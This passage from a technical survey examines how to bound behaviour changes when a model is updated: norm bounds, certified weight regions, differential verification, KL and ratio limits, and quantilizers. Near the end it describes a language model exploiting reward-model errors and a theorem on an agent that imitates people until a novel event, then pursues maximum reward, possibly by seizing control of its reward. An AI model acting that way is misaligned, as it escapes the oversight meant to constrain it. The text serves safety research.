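Δ*W* = δ*z*ᵀ / |*z*|²

and its size is |δ| / |*z*|. If δ has length 2 and *z* has length 10, this is 0.2. Finding δ requires working backward from the desired logits through the later layers, so the formula holds only where those layers are invertible. The solution has rank one. More generally, the smallest change that alters the answers to *s* requests has rank at most *s*, so limiting an adapter's rank does not prevent it from changing a few chosen answers.

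To test the formula, they trained a five-layer network to sort points in a plane into four classes. They then retrained one layer at a time to flip the class of one point, with a penalty on the size of the change. No successful change was smaller than the theoretical minimum, but the best ones came close. A change of 0.110 to the fourth layer flipped the class, compared with a minimum of 0.104. For the fifth layer, the change was 0.112 and the minimum was 0.105.

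In a ten-layer linear network, changing several layers together required a smaller total change than changing one alone. The margin bound grows exponentially with depth, but it was much closer to the changes that training found than that growth would suggest. These results are weak evidence about language models, because the network was linear and had only 32 units per layer.

The gap was wider in an image classifier, ResNet18. Evans and Tanner had trained it so that pruning, which sets some weights to zero, would make it misclassify certain images. For one image, the margin was 2.55 and the estimated weight sensitivity was about 564, so the bound ruled out a flip for any weight change smaller than about 0.003. The classification flipped at a change between 0.073 and 0.091, more than 20 times as large. A developer who relied on this bound would reject many updates that change nothing important.

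### Making transformers less sensitive

If large norms are the problem, a developer could train a model to have smaller ones. Transformers make this difficult because standard self-attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. It compares tokens by taking dot products of vectors that both depend on the input, so a longer input vector can make the output much more sensitive to changes in the input. Skip connections also make it difficult because they add a block's output to its input. Even if the block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and over 32 such blocks the constant could reach 2^32, or about 4.3 billion.

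Newhouse and colleagues changed both parts by scaling down the dot products in attention and replacing each sum with a weighted average of the input and the block's output. They also removed the usual normalization of activations and limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict web text. The table shows the results for three limits and for an ordinary model. The third column shows how often the model's top prediction for the next token was correct.

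| Limit on each matrix's norm | Guaranteed limit on input sensitivity | Accuracy | Largest activation observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The model lost almost half its accuracy when the limit was low enough to give a meaningful guarantee. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required a limit of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training data. The small activations suggest that the model operates nowhere near this limit, but they don't prove that the same is true for other inputs.

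Smaller networks did better. A three-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a limit below 2. Two simple image classifiers with the same accuracy, about 45%, had limits of 15.2 and 7,618.8, and the one with the lower limit was harder to fool with altered images. Training choices can therefore greatly reduce the limit without lowering accuracy, at least in shallow networks.

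These guarantees all cover changes to the input. They help with weight changes only indirectly, by limiting how much later layers can amplify the difference a weight change causes. A limit on norms also doesn't keep a model near its reference. For example, a layer could change from the identity matrix to its negative, which reverses every vector, while its norm stayed at 1. A developer would need a separate limit on the distance from the reference.

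### Why multiplying norms exaggerates the change

Bounds for single components can be accurate. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that, in one common setting, softmax's output changes by at most half as much as its input, and that the same bound holds for a family of distance measures. The researchers measured ratios as high as 0.4999 on attention scores from GPT-2 and 0.4995 on those from Qwen3.

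Large and colleagues observe that the bound for a single changed layer is also fairly tight for gradient updates, because these align with the layer's inputs. For one training example with layer input *x*, the gradient is a matrix of the form *gx*ᵀ, where *g* measures how the layer's output should change. Multiplying *x* by this matrix scales its length by the full spectral norm, while multiplying a vector perpendicular to *x* gives zero.

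Most of the exaggeration comes from multiplying the norms of many layers. The product can be accurate only if the vector leaving each layer points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each has norm 2, so the product is 4, but together they return any positive input unchanged. In a network of 32 such layers, raising every weight by 0.1% changes the output by about 3%, or 0.03 for an input of length 1. The formula's bound on that change is 370 million.

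The formula further exaggerates the change in output because it ignores that ReLU can erase a difference by setting both versions of a number to zero. It also covers every input up to length *B*, including ones no user would ever send.

However, no formula based only on the norms can do much better. A network with one weight of 2 in each of 32 layers has the same norms as the previous example, but raising each of its weights by 0.1% moves the output by about 140 million. Telling the two networks apart requires looking at the matrices themselves. Finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is computationally hard, so researchers compute upper bounds instead, and some compute certificates for a particular network and set of inputs.

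### Local and average estimates

A local estimate uses the slope of the output with respect to the weights, measured on an actual request at the current weights. It accounts for how the layers really interact, including differences that cancel out. Evans and Tanner got their sensitivity of 564 for ResNet18 this way. They also applied a local version of their exact formula to the language model Phi-2 and estimated that they could compress its matrices from rank 2,560 to about 1,900 without changing its answers on the requests they examined. The more cautious margin bound gave a rank of about 2,100. Later layers were more sensitive to changes than earlier ones.

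Evans and Tanner describe the Phi-2 estimate as a tool for analyzing sensitivity, not a formal certificate, because the slope can change as the weights move. Suppose part of a network computes 100 × max(0, *w* − 1), and *w* is 0.9. The output and slope are both 0, so a local estimate predicts that small changes to *w* will have no effect. But raising *w* to 1.1 increases the output to 10. The same caveat applies to their ResNet18 threshold of 0.003, since sensitivity might be higher a short distance from where it was measured.

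An average-case estimate considers random changes instead of the worst one. In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) studied hardware in which individual neurons occasionally fail and output zero. They criticize spectral-norm bounds for growing exponentially with depth. If failures are rare and independent, layers are wide and the network is smooth enough, they can estimate the mean and variance of the resulting error without this growth. The variance shrinks as the layers get wider, because the effects of individual failures tend to average out. They guarantee that, with high probability, the error will stay below a chosen size.

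Training selects weight changes because they alter the output, whereas a faulty chip may fail at random. Consider a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, in which an update changes every weight by 0.0001. If the signs of the changes are random, the output for an input vector of length 1 typically moves by about 0.003. If the signs align with those of an input vector of length 1 whose entries are all the same size, the output for that vector moves by 0.1, about 32 times as far. An estimate that averages over random changes may therefore be reasonable for requests unrelated to users' recent feedback, but it is likely to be too low for requests that resemble that feedback.

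## Certified safe regions for the weights

A bound based on norms has to cover every network with those norms and every possible input, though a developer cares about only one network and usually has a test set of inputs on which that network's behavior matters. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) uses the network and the test set to find a region of weight space in which every setting of the weights provably passes the test. Any later update that stays inside this region also passes, so the developer doesn't need to test that requirement again.

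### A guarantee for every possible update

The method starts with a specification, a function φ that scores the model with weights θ on an input *x* with correct answer *y*. Lower scores are better. For refusal, φ could be 1 when the model answers a harmful request and 0 when it refuses, so that the average of φ is the failure rate. An update mechanism *M* is any procedure that takes the current weights and a new dataset *D*′ and returns a change to the weights. It is δ-safe if

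for every *D*′: average of φ(θ + *M*(θ, *D*′), *x*, *y*) ≤ δ

where the average is over inputs from the original task. "Every *D*′" includes datasets written by an attacker. It also includes the empty dataset, so the original model must meet the requirement itself. A mechanism that never changes anything is δ-safe, and the definition promises nothing about how well the model learns its new task.

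A locally invariant domain is a connected region of weight space that contains θ and in which every point meets the requirement. With such a region, a developer can make any training procedure δ-safe by projecting each proposed update onto it, a step that engineers also use in adaptive controllers. The proof depends only on where the weights end up, so it holds whether the proposed update came from supervised training, reinforcement learning or an attacker. It does require that an attacker cannot alter the software that does the projecting.

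### Interval arithmetic by hand

Nobody can test every point in a region, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restrict the search to simple shapes, mainly boxes, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit. Interval arithmetic bounds the outputs of every network whose weights lie in a box at once. The sum of [*p*, *q*] and [*r*, *s*] is [*p* + *r*, *q* + *s*]. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of endpoints. ReLU applies to each endpoint separately.

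The network in the earlier example multiplies its input *x* by *a* and then by *b*, and refuses whenever the result exceeds 0.5. Both weights are 1, and a harmful request has *x* = 1. If each weight may lie anywhere in [0.8, 1.2], the first layer's output lies in [0.8, 1.2] and the second layer's in [0.64, 1.44], so every network in this box refuses the request. If an attack lowers both weights to 0.7, projection returns them to 0.8, and the output is 0.64. If an attack lowers only *b*, to 0.49, projection returns *b* to 0.8, and the network still refuses. Freezing *a* alone did not stop that attack. The box cannot be much bigger, because with limits of 0.7 and 1.3 the lowest output is 0.49.

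Adding a third weight shows how the method can fail. Suppose the network multiplies *ax* by *b* and by *c*, and subtracts the second product from the first. Let *a* lie in [0.8, 1.2], *b* in [1.9, 2.1] and *c* in [0.9, 1.1]. For *x* = 1 the two products lie in [1.52, 2.52] and [0.72, 1.32], so interval arithmetic puts the difference in [0.20, 1.80] and cannot certify the box. But every network in the box outputs at least 0.8 × (1.9 − 1.1) = 0.64. The bound of 0.20 is too low because interval arithmetic combined a low *a* in the first product with a high *a* in the second, although both products use the same *a*.

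A zonotope preserves such connections by representing each quantity as a center plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Here *a* is 1 + 0.2*e*, and the two products contain 0.4*e* and 0.2*e*, so subtraction leaves only 0.2*e*. The resulting range, [0.56, 1.44], is enough to certify the box. Zonotopes require more computation than interval bounds, which take at most four times as much as running the network normally. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) recommends interval bounds as a baseline for large models, where finer representations may be intractable. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allow for zonotopes but use boxes in their experiments.

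### Searching for a large box

A box of zero width around the original weights is valid but useless, so the method looks for a large one. It gives each weight its own interval and adjusts all the limits by gradient steps to increase

size of the box + λ × (δ − worst-case average of φ in the box)

The number λ sets the penalty for violating the requirement. When the worst case exceeds δ, the program raises λ, which pushes the next steps toward a smaller box. When the worst case falls below δ, it lowers λ and the box grows. This alternation is called a primal-dual method. It needs a smooth φ, so the program replaces accuracy with the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. After the search, the program recalculates the worst case for the finished box using actual accuracy. Only this calculation counts as the certificate, so a poor search can produce a small box but not a false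 certificate.

A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one, because the search can add volume by giving wide intervals to weights that hardly matter while almost freezing the ones the next task needs. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but boxes from early in the search allowed the best learning on the next task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes, certify each, and project an update onto either the nearest one or the one that gives the lowest loss on the new data.

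### Several tasks and limited samples

After the model learns a second task, the developer computes a box for that task and keeps its overlap with the first box. If one weight may lie in [0.8, 1.2] for the first task and in [1.1, 1.5] for the second, it must stay in [1.1, 1.2] from then on. The allowed region can only shrink as tasks are added. A developer who has kept examples from earlier tasks can instead compute a new box around the current weights that meets every task's requirements.

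The requirement concerns an average over all possible inputs, but the developer has only a sample. If φ lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the necessary correction. With *N* independent examples and probability at least 1 − β,

true average ≤ worst-case average on the sample + √[ln(1/β) / 2*N*]

With 1,000 examples and β = 0.05, the correction is 3.9 percentage points, so a worst-case failure rate of 6% on the sample guarantees a rate below 10%. The inequality covers the whole box at once only if the examples were not used to choose the box, so the developer should set some aside for the final certificate.

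Certifying limits on rare harms takes far more data. Reducing the correction to one in 100,000 would take about 15 billion examples. If the worst case on the sample contains no failures, a sharper formula certifies a failure rate of at most one in 100,000 with about 300,000 examples.

### Experiments on images and text

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a whole network only for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers, with about 1,800 weights in total, and one dense layer. It learned the digits two at a time. When choosing among all the digits seen so far, its average accuracy was competitive with that of methods that offer no guarantee. When it only had to tell odd digits from even ones, it remembered the first pair better than those methods did. Training on two pairs took 43 seconds, including 13 for the search, compared with 16 for ordinary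 training.

For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they used ResNet18, which has about 11 million weights. They trained the whole network on the first pair of classes, then froze everything except the final classifier and certified only that layer. When the task was to tell animals from vehicles, their method's measured accuracy was consistently higher than that of the other methods, but its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the other methods' measured accuracy.

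The text experiments also certified only a linear layer, which classified the frozen outputs of commercial and open embedding models (language models that turn a text into a vector). The hate speech classifier first learned from a dataset called Jigsaw and then from one of five other datasets. The certificate set a minimum for its accuracy on Jigsaw, averaged over the two classes. Staying inside the certified region sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new data, but in other cases the classifier matched or beat a baseline trained with elastic weight consolidation. A sentiment classifier trained on English reviews and then adapted to other languages gave similar results.

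We can learn little from these text results about updating a whole language model. In a single linear layer, each weight affects the output only once, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range of outputs for each example, without the overestimate that occurs in the three-weight network.

### InterContiNet and the gap between certified and measured accuracy

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced InterContiNet, an earlier method that also confines learning to boxes. For each task, the method first trains the center of each weight's interval in the usual way. It then holds the centers fixed and shrinks the intervals until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the ordinary accuracy. Each task's box lies inside the previous task's box.

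On images of clothing, the network had 95.3% accuracy after its first task. With the fraction set to 95%, the method guaranteed that accuracy on that task would never fall below 90.5%. With the fraction set to 5%, the guaranteed minimum was under 5%, but measured accuracy stayed above 90% throughout training. The guaranteed minimum can therefore be far below the accuracy that ordinary training produces. A developer who fears an attacker should still rely on the guaranteed minimum, since the attacker may look for the point in the box with the lowest accuracy.

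The table compares average accuracy after five tasks against that of two methods without guarantees. Learning without forgetting (LwF) discourages changes in the model's outputs instead of its weights. The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 400 units, and the CIFAR-10 network was AlexNet, an early image classifier.

| Dataset and question | Elastic weight consolidation | LwF | InterContiNet |
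|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, which of two digits, pair known | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.9% |
| MNIST, two-way answer, pair unknown | 76.9% | 82.8% | 77.8% |
| MNIST, which of ten digits | 18.9% | 49.4% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, which of two classes, pair known | 67.3% | 93.0% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, two-way answer, pair unknown | 70.3% | 77.0% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-10, which of ten classes | 11.8% | 13.9% | 19.1% |

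InterContiNet performed about as well as elastic weight consolidation or better, but usually worse than LwF. Its guarantees on CIFAR-10 were nearly useless. Wołczyk and colleagues set the fraction to 10% there, so the guaranteed accuracy was at most 10%, while guessing between the two classes gives 50%.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues object that InterContiNet accepts any valid box instead of searching for a large one, that its intervals tend to collapse, and that it makes no correction for finite samples. Its guarantees apply only to the training examples. They also see its learning rates, which ranged from 10⁻²⁰ to 1,000, as a sign of numerical instability. On the two MNIST tasks, InterContiNet's search for boxes took 52 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for their method.

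### Certifying an agent's choices

In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) apply the same method to reinforcement learning. In one test, an agent crosses a frozen lake on a 4 × 4 grid without falling into holes. For every position where some move leads into a hole, they list the safe moves. They then find a box of weights in which the agent's preferred move is always on the list, and train the agent to cross a second lake with holes in different places.

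All the adapted agents learned to cross the second lake. Back on the first lake, the agent trained without limits avoided the holes in 10% of attempts, compared with 60% for the agent trained with elastic weight consolidation and 100% for the one trained within the certified box. On a larger grid, the box left less room to learn, and the agent trained within it crossed the second lake 88% of the time, while the others crossed it 100% of the time.

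The certificate covers only the old lake, so an agent that provably avoids the old holes could fall into new ones. The proof also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. It establishes that this action is safe by showing that the safe actions together have a probability above *m*/(*m* + 1), where *m* is the largest number of safe actions in any critical position. If *m* is 3, the threshold is 75%, so an agent that samples its actions, as language models usually sample tokens, could still choose an unsafe one almost a quarter of the time.

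### Comparing two given networks

A developer can instead wait until an update exists and compare the new network with the old one. This is called differential verification. For two networks *f* and *f*′ with the same layout, it tries to prove that

|*f*′(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| < ε for every input *x* in a chosen region

The weights are now fixed and the input varies, so the proof can cover inputs that are not in any test set. But the developer has to repeat the proof after every update.

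Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, show why bounding two networks separately gives a loose bound on their difference. If *f*(*x*) = 2*x*, *f*′(*x*) = 2.1*x* and *x* lies in [−1, 1], the separate ranges are [−2, 2] and [−2.1, 2.1], and subtracting them gives [−4.1, 4.1]. The true difference is 0.1*x*, which stays within [−0.1, 0.1]. ReluDiff therefore bounds the difference directly, layer by layer, and splits the input region into smaller pieces when the bound is too loose.

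Paulsen and colleagues tested it on networks whose weights they had cut from 32 bits to 16. It proved 745 of 842 statements, while two general-purpose tools each proved at most 413. On the largest network, with 4,096 hidden neurons, it proved only 22 of 100 statements in which every pixel could vary slightly. Cutting the precision of the weights is also a much milder change than training on new data.

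Later tools are faster. *NeuroDiff* (2020) uses tighter approximations, and in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), Teuber, Kern and colleagues use zonotopes to track the difference between the two networks. On networks that classify particle jets, their tool had a median speed more than 300 times that of a leading general-purpose verifier. They prove agreement only where the old network is confident, because a small change in outputs can flip an answer with a small margin. If the old network gives one class a probability of at least 90%, that class's logit exceeds every other by at least ln 9, or about 2.2.

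Problems of this kind are coNP-complete, so no known method solves all of them quickly. *SimCert* (2026) offers probabilistic certificates instead. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes verification as still limited for networks with reduced precision, the kind of change ReluDiff was tested on. Transformers are harder to verify because softmax and layer normalization can't be encoded exactly in the linear arithmetic that exact verifiers use. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) handles these operations with approximate bounds, which never certify a false claim but may fail to certify a true one.

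### Regions too small to learn in

Interval bounds get looser as networks become deeper and wider. A wide interval in an early layer widens the ranges in every layer after it, so the search tends to give early layers very narrow intervals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in a deep enough network the early layers may be effectively frozen. The model could then hardly learn, even though its certificate would be valid.

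This already happened on MNIST. After Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified the first pair of digits, their model reached only 20% accuracy on the second. Freezing the weights most important to the first pair, so that the search could concentrate on the rest, raised this to 39% at best. Accuracy reached 73% when they froze 82.5% of the weights and used sample data from the second pair to decide which to leave free. Results varied widely between runs. An online learner could use recent requests to guess what it will need to learn next, but the guess will be worst when users start asking for something new.

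### What the requirement leaves out

Even a large region protects only the stated requirement on the stated kind of input. The Jigsaw certificate covers accuracy on Jigsaw comments, not on other datasets or new kinds of abuse. An average can also hide concentrated failures. If a certificate guarantees that a model refuses 95% of the requests in a test set, an update inside the region may still make the model answer every request about one poison, as long as those requests make up less than 5% of the set.

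The requirement is even harder to write for a model that produces free text. A developer can calculate the probability that a reply begins with a fixed refusal phrase, and in principle bound it over a box. But the models that Lee and colleagues attacked often gave safe answers without any standard refusal phrase, and a reply can also begin with a refusal and then comply. Certifying harmlessness itself would require a formula that scores every possible reply and a bound on the total probability of the harmful ones.

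## Anchoring to a reference model with KL divergence

A developer can avoid defining harm by requiring the adapted model's whole distribution of replies to stay close to the reference model's. If the reference model passed its tests, a model that gives almost the same replies with almost the same probabilities should be almost as safe. Developers usually measure closeness with KL divergence, the average log ratio between the two models' probabilities. A small KL divergence keeps common behavior from changing much, but it allows rare harms to become thousands of times more frequent.

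### The penalized objective and its optimum

Developers who train a language model on human preferences usually start by training a reward model, a separate network that predicts how highly people would rate a reply. The reward model makes mistakes, and the language model can learn to exploit them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard remedy, which is to maximize

average reward − β × KL(new ‖ reference)

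The number β sets how heavily divergence is penalized. If β is 0.1, moving one nat away from the reference model reduces the objective as much as losing 0.1 points of reward. The training program estimates the divergence from the replies it samples. For each token, it subtracts the log probability under the reference model from the log probability under the new model, then adds up these differences to estimate the divergence for the whole reply.

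This objective has an exact solution. For a given request, the best distribution over replies *y* is

optimum(*y*) = reference(*y*) × exp(reward(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's replies, and makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence shows that the objective, for any new model, equals

β ln *Z* − β × KL(new ‖ optimum)

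The first term doesn't depend on the new model, and the second is never positive, so their sum is largest when the new model matches the optimum, which makes the second term zero.

Suppose the reference model gives one reply with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and the second earns one more point of reward. The optimal policy gives the second reply 23% of the time with β = 1 and 86% of the time with β = 0.25. A reply that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, points out that language models usually give every token some probability, so even a terrible reply has a probability above zero, though it may be extremely small.

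### What a KL budget allows for a rare event

Suppose a developer keeps the divergence on a request below some budget, and wants to know how often the new model could do harm. Sort all possible replies into harmful ones and others. Let *p* be the total probability of the harmful ones under the reference model and *q* their total under the new model. The full KL divergence is the divergence between these two-way summaries plus terms for differences within each group. Those terms cannot be negative, so

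*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) ≤ KL(new ‖ reference)

This is a case of the data processing inequality, by which merging outcomes never increases KL divergence. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) uses this inequality to study how far a company can shift a commercial model's recommendations by changing the prompt. If the model recommends an option 90% of the time, bringing it to even odds takes a KL divergence of at least 0.51 nats. At 99.9%, it takes at least 2.76 nats. A small KL budget therefore protects behavior that the reference model almost always shows.

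It protects much less against behavior that the reference model almost never shows. The table shows the highest harmful rate that each budget allows, found by solving the inequality. The last column is for a ratio bound, which limits how many times more likely any single reply may become.

| Reference rate | KL budget of 0.1 nats | KL budget of 1 nat | Ratio bound of 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 0.11% |
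| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 0.00011% |
| One in a billion | 0.68% | 5.9% | 0.00000011% |

If a reference model gives harmful replies at a rate of one in a million, a KL limit of 0.1 nats per response allows the new model to give them up to 1.2% of the time, a 12,000-fold increase. KL divergence averages the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities over the new model's replies, so a huge ratio on 1.2% of replies contributes only 1.2% of its logarithm. Because of the logarithm, making harmful replies a thousand times rarer in the reference model lowers the limit only from 1.2% to 0.68%.

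Per-token budgets can look much stricter than they are. A budget of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a 1,000-token response, which is enough to raise the probability of a harm from one in a million to 9.5%. To hold the increase to tenfold, the developer would have to limit the divergence to about 0.000014 nats for the whole response. That would leave almost no room for learning. The harmless shift in the earlier example, from even odds to 60–40 between two variable names, would require more than 1,400 times that much divergence.

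The guarantee is weaker still if the budget is an average over requests, as it usually is in training. *ThinkSafe* (2026) proves that moving all of a model's probability onto a chosen set of replies requires a KL divergence of at least −ln α nats, where α is the set's probability under the reference model. For a set with a probability of one in a million, the minimum is 13.8 nats. If one request in 1,000 asks about poisons, and harmful replies to it have that probability, a model could answer every such request harmfully and leave all its other behavior unchanged with an average divergence of only 0.014 nats.

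### A model that reaches the limit

A simple change to the reference model is enough to reach these figures. It multiplies the probability of every harmful reply by *q*/*p* and that of every other reply by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). The replies within each group keep their relative probabilities, so the extra terms are zero and the inequality becomes an equality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses this kind of two-part reweighting in its proofs and shows how a model that writes one token at a time can produce the required distribution over whole replies.

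Training could produce the same result. Suppose a faulty reward model scores every harmful reply exactly one point higher than every other reply. The optimum of the penalized objective then multiplies the probabilities of all harmful replies by one factor and those of all other replies by another. With β at about 0.106, the probability of a harmful reply rises from one in a million to 1.2%, while the KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.1 nats.

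The calculation shows what a budget allows, not what training is likely to produce, since most faults in a reward model won't single out harmful replies so precisely. A developer would also notice a harmful rate of 1.2% on ordinary requests, because 1,000 test replies would contain about 12 harmful ones. The greater danger is harm on requests that the developer doesn't test.

### Limiting the ratio instead of its average

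A ratio bound of 0.1 nats means that no reply may become more than e^0.1, or about 1.105, times as likely as under the reference model. Summing over all harmful replies gives the same limit on their total probability, so the harmful rate can rise to at most 10.5% above the reference model's rate. The developer doesn't have to know which replies are harmful. Ratio bounds also accumulate much more slowly over a long response than KL limits do. At 0.001 nats per token, a ratio bound lets a 1,000-token response become at most 2.7 times as likely, while a KL limit with the same total of 1 nat allows a one-in-a-million harm to become 95,000 times as likely.

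A ratio bound implies a KL bound of the same size, because an average cannot exceed the maximum, but a KL bound does not imply a ratio bound. The harm that either bound allows also depends on how often the reference model gives harmful replies. Showing with 95% confidence that this rate is below one in a million takes about three million test replies with no harmful ones. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) proposes a way to estimate such small probabilities for a fixed input. The method trains the model on a smooth substitute for the rare event, so it doesn't need examples of the event to start.

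The penalized objective does give a ratio bound if the reward is bounded. Suppose all rewards lie within a range *R*. Then *Z* is at least exp(lowest reward/β), and it follows that

optimum(*y*) ≤ exp(*R*/β) × reference(*y*)

If the reward has a range of 1 and β = 1, no reply can become more than 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference model. With β = 0.1 the limit is about 22,000 times, and with β = 0.01 it is about 10⁴³ times, which is no limit in practice. To keep every reply from becoming more than ten times as likely, β must be at least 0.43 times the reward range.

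*SAGE* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a related result and treats it as a drawback. On some hard problems, the reference model almost never finds a rewarded solution. If it finds one once in a million attempts and β equals the maximum reward, the total variation distance between the optimum and the reference model is at most 1.7 in a million, so the model barely learns. A strong penalty holds back rare successes just as it does rare harms, because its effect depends only on probabilities and rewards.

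The bound applies to the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. A partly trained model can have a small KL divergence and still have a very large ratio on a few replies. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that limits the ratio while the model is in use. The program draws candidate replies and accepts or rejects them at random, with probabilities chosen so that the accepted replies follow a distribution between the safe model's and the newly trained model's. It uses data from the safe model to set the limit so that average harm stays below a level the user has chosen. This guarantee assumes that the environment doesn't change. In experiments on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit improved the results because the program wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs.

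### Quantilizers and near access-freeness

Researchers in two other fields have also arrived at ratio bounds. One was Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who worked on agents that pursue a badly specified goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced her proposal, the quantilizer, as a safer alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. Such an agent, told only to make money on the stock market, might cause a crash because nobody included crashes in its score.

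A quantilizer starts from a reference distribution over actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction, say the top 1%. No action can then be more than 100 times as likely as it was in the reference distribution, so a disaster with a reference probability of one in a million has a probability of at most one in 10,000. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A KL limit of 4.6 nats alone would allow the same disaster a probability of up to 38%. Drawing 100 replies from a reference model and keeping the one with the highest score also limits the increase in any reply's probability to 100-fold, since a reply must be drawn to be chosen.

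If the score might omit any harm, the worst case depends only on the largest ratio, because the omitted harm could fall on the action whose probability increased by the largest factor. For a given largest ratio, choosing from the top of the ranking gives the highest expected score. The argument assumes that actions drawn from the reference distribution do little harm on average. *When to use quantilization* offers a reason to expect this when the same person writes the score and provides the examples. The person may forget to penalize some failures, but is unlikely to forget mistakes they often make.

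The other ratio bound comes from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which aims to stop a model from reproducing protected works in its training data. For each work, the paper compares the model with a "safe" model trained without access to that work. A model is *k*-near access-free if, for any request and any protected work, no output is more than 2^*k* times as likely as under the safe model. The chance of copying a work is then at most 2^*k* times the chance that the safe model would produce it by accident. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) uses the same definition.

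Vyas and colleagues also give a version based on KL divergence, which adds the assumption that the log ratio is close to its average except with some small probability δ. Under this assumption, the copying probability is at most a multiple of the safe model's, plus δ. The two-part model that raises harm from one in a million to 1.2% violates the assumption for any useful δ. Its log ratio is about −0.01 on most replies and about 9.4 on the harmful ones, so δ has to be at least 1.2%. A developer who relies on KL divergence must therefore show separately that the log ratio has no such tail, which takes about as much testing as measuring the rare harm directly.

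To build a protected model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data into two parts so that each protected work is in only one of them. They train a model on each part and use both to restrict a third model trained on everything. In one demonstration, they planted many copies of two images in a set of small photographs. The model trained on everything reproduced both images, and each of the partial models reproduced one. The guarantee still applied to the restricted model, because each image was absent from one partial model's training data.

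### When the reference model is an imitation

Every limit so far assumes that the developer can trust the reference model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the reference model is often only an imitation of people the developer trusts. The developer wants the new model to behave in ways those people might, but measures its distance from the imitation.

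KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so two divergences can be small while the third is infinite. Suppose the people never take a certain action, while the imitation and the new model each take it 5% of the time. The divergence of the new model from the imitation is 0, and the divergence of the people from the imitation is about 0.05. But the divergence of the new model from the people is infinite, because they never take that action. Training an imitator makes the divergence of the people from the imitation small, which penalizes the imitator heavily for ruling out actions people take but only lightly for allowing actions they never take.

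Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that even an ideal imitator has this problem. They study Solomonoff induction, which averages the predictions of all computable predictors and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any predictor that fits the people's behavior so far, and any simple event that has never happened, another program can make the same predictions until the event occurs and pursue maximum reward from then on. It needs only a little extra code to describe the event, the reward and a search for the best actions. Both programs fit the past data equally well, so the imitator has to leave some weight on the reward-seeking one.

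A trained agent can exploit this by waiting for the event and then acting as the reward-seeking program would. If the extra code takes 1,000 bits, this adds at most about 693 nats of KL divergence, however long the agent acts. A limit of 0.001 nats per token would allow that much divergence after 700,000 tokens. More training data helps very little, because there is always some simple event that has never happened. The complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

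The theorem is alarming only where near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the agent could get it by seizing control of its own reward. Solomonoff induction also cannot be computed, and a language model may rule out strange behavior more readily than an ideal reasoner would. Still, an online learner's reference model has a similar weakness. Testers have checked its behavior on familiar requests, but its probabilities in unfamiliar situations may not reflect what they would approve of.

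Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. The original Mixtral played the student and was also the reference model. The agent earned more reward when a separate classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. An ordinary penalty was hard to tune because the agent ignored a weak one after finding a high-reward strategy and never learned under a strong one. They therefore built a hard limit on total KL divergence into the agent, set at 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

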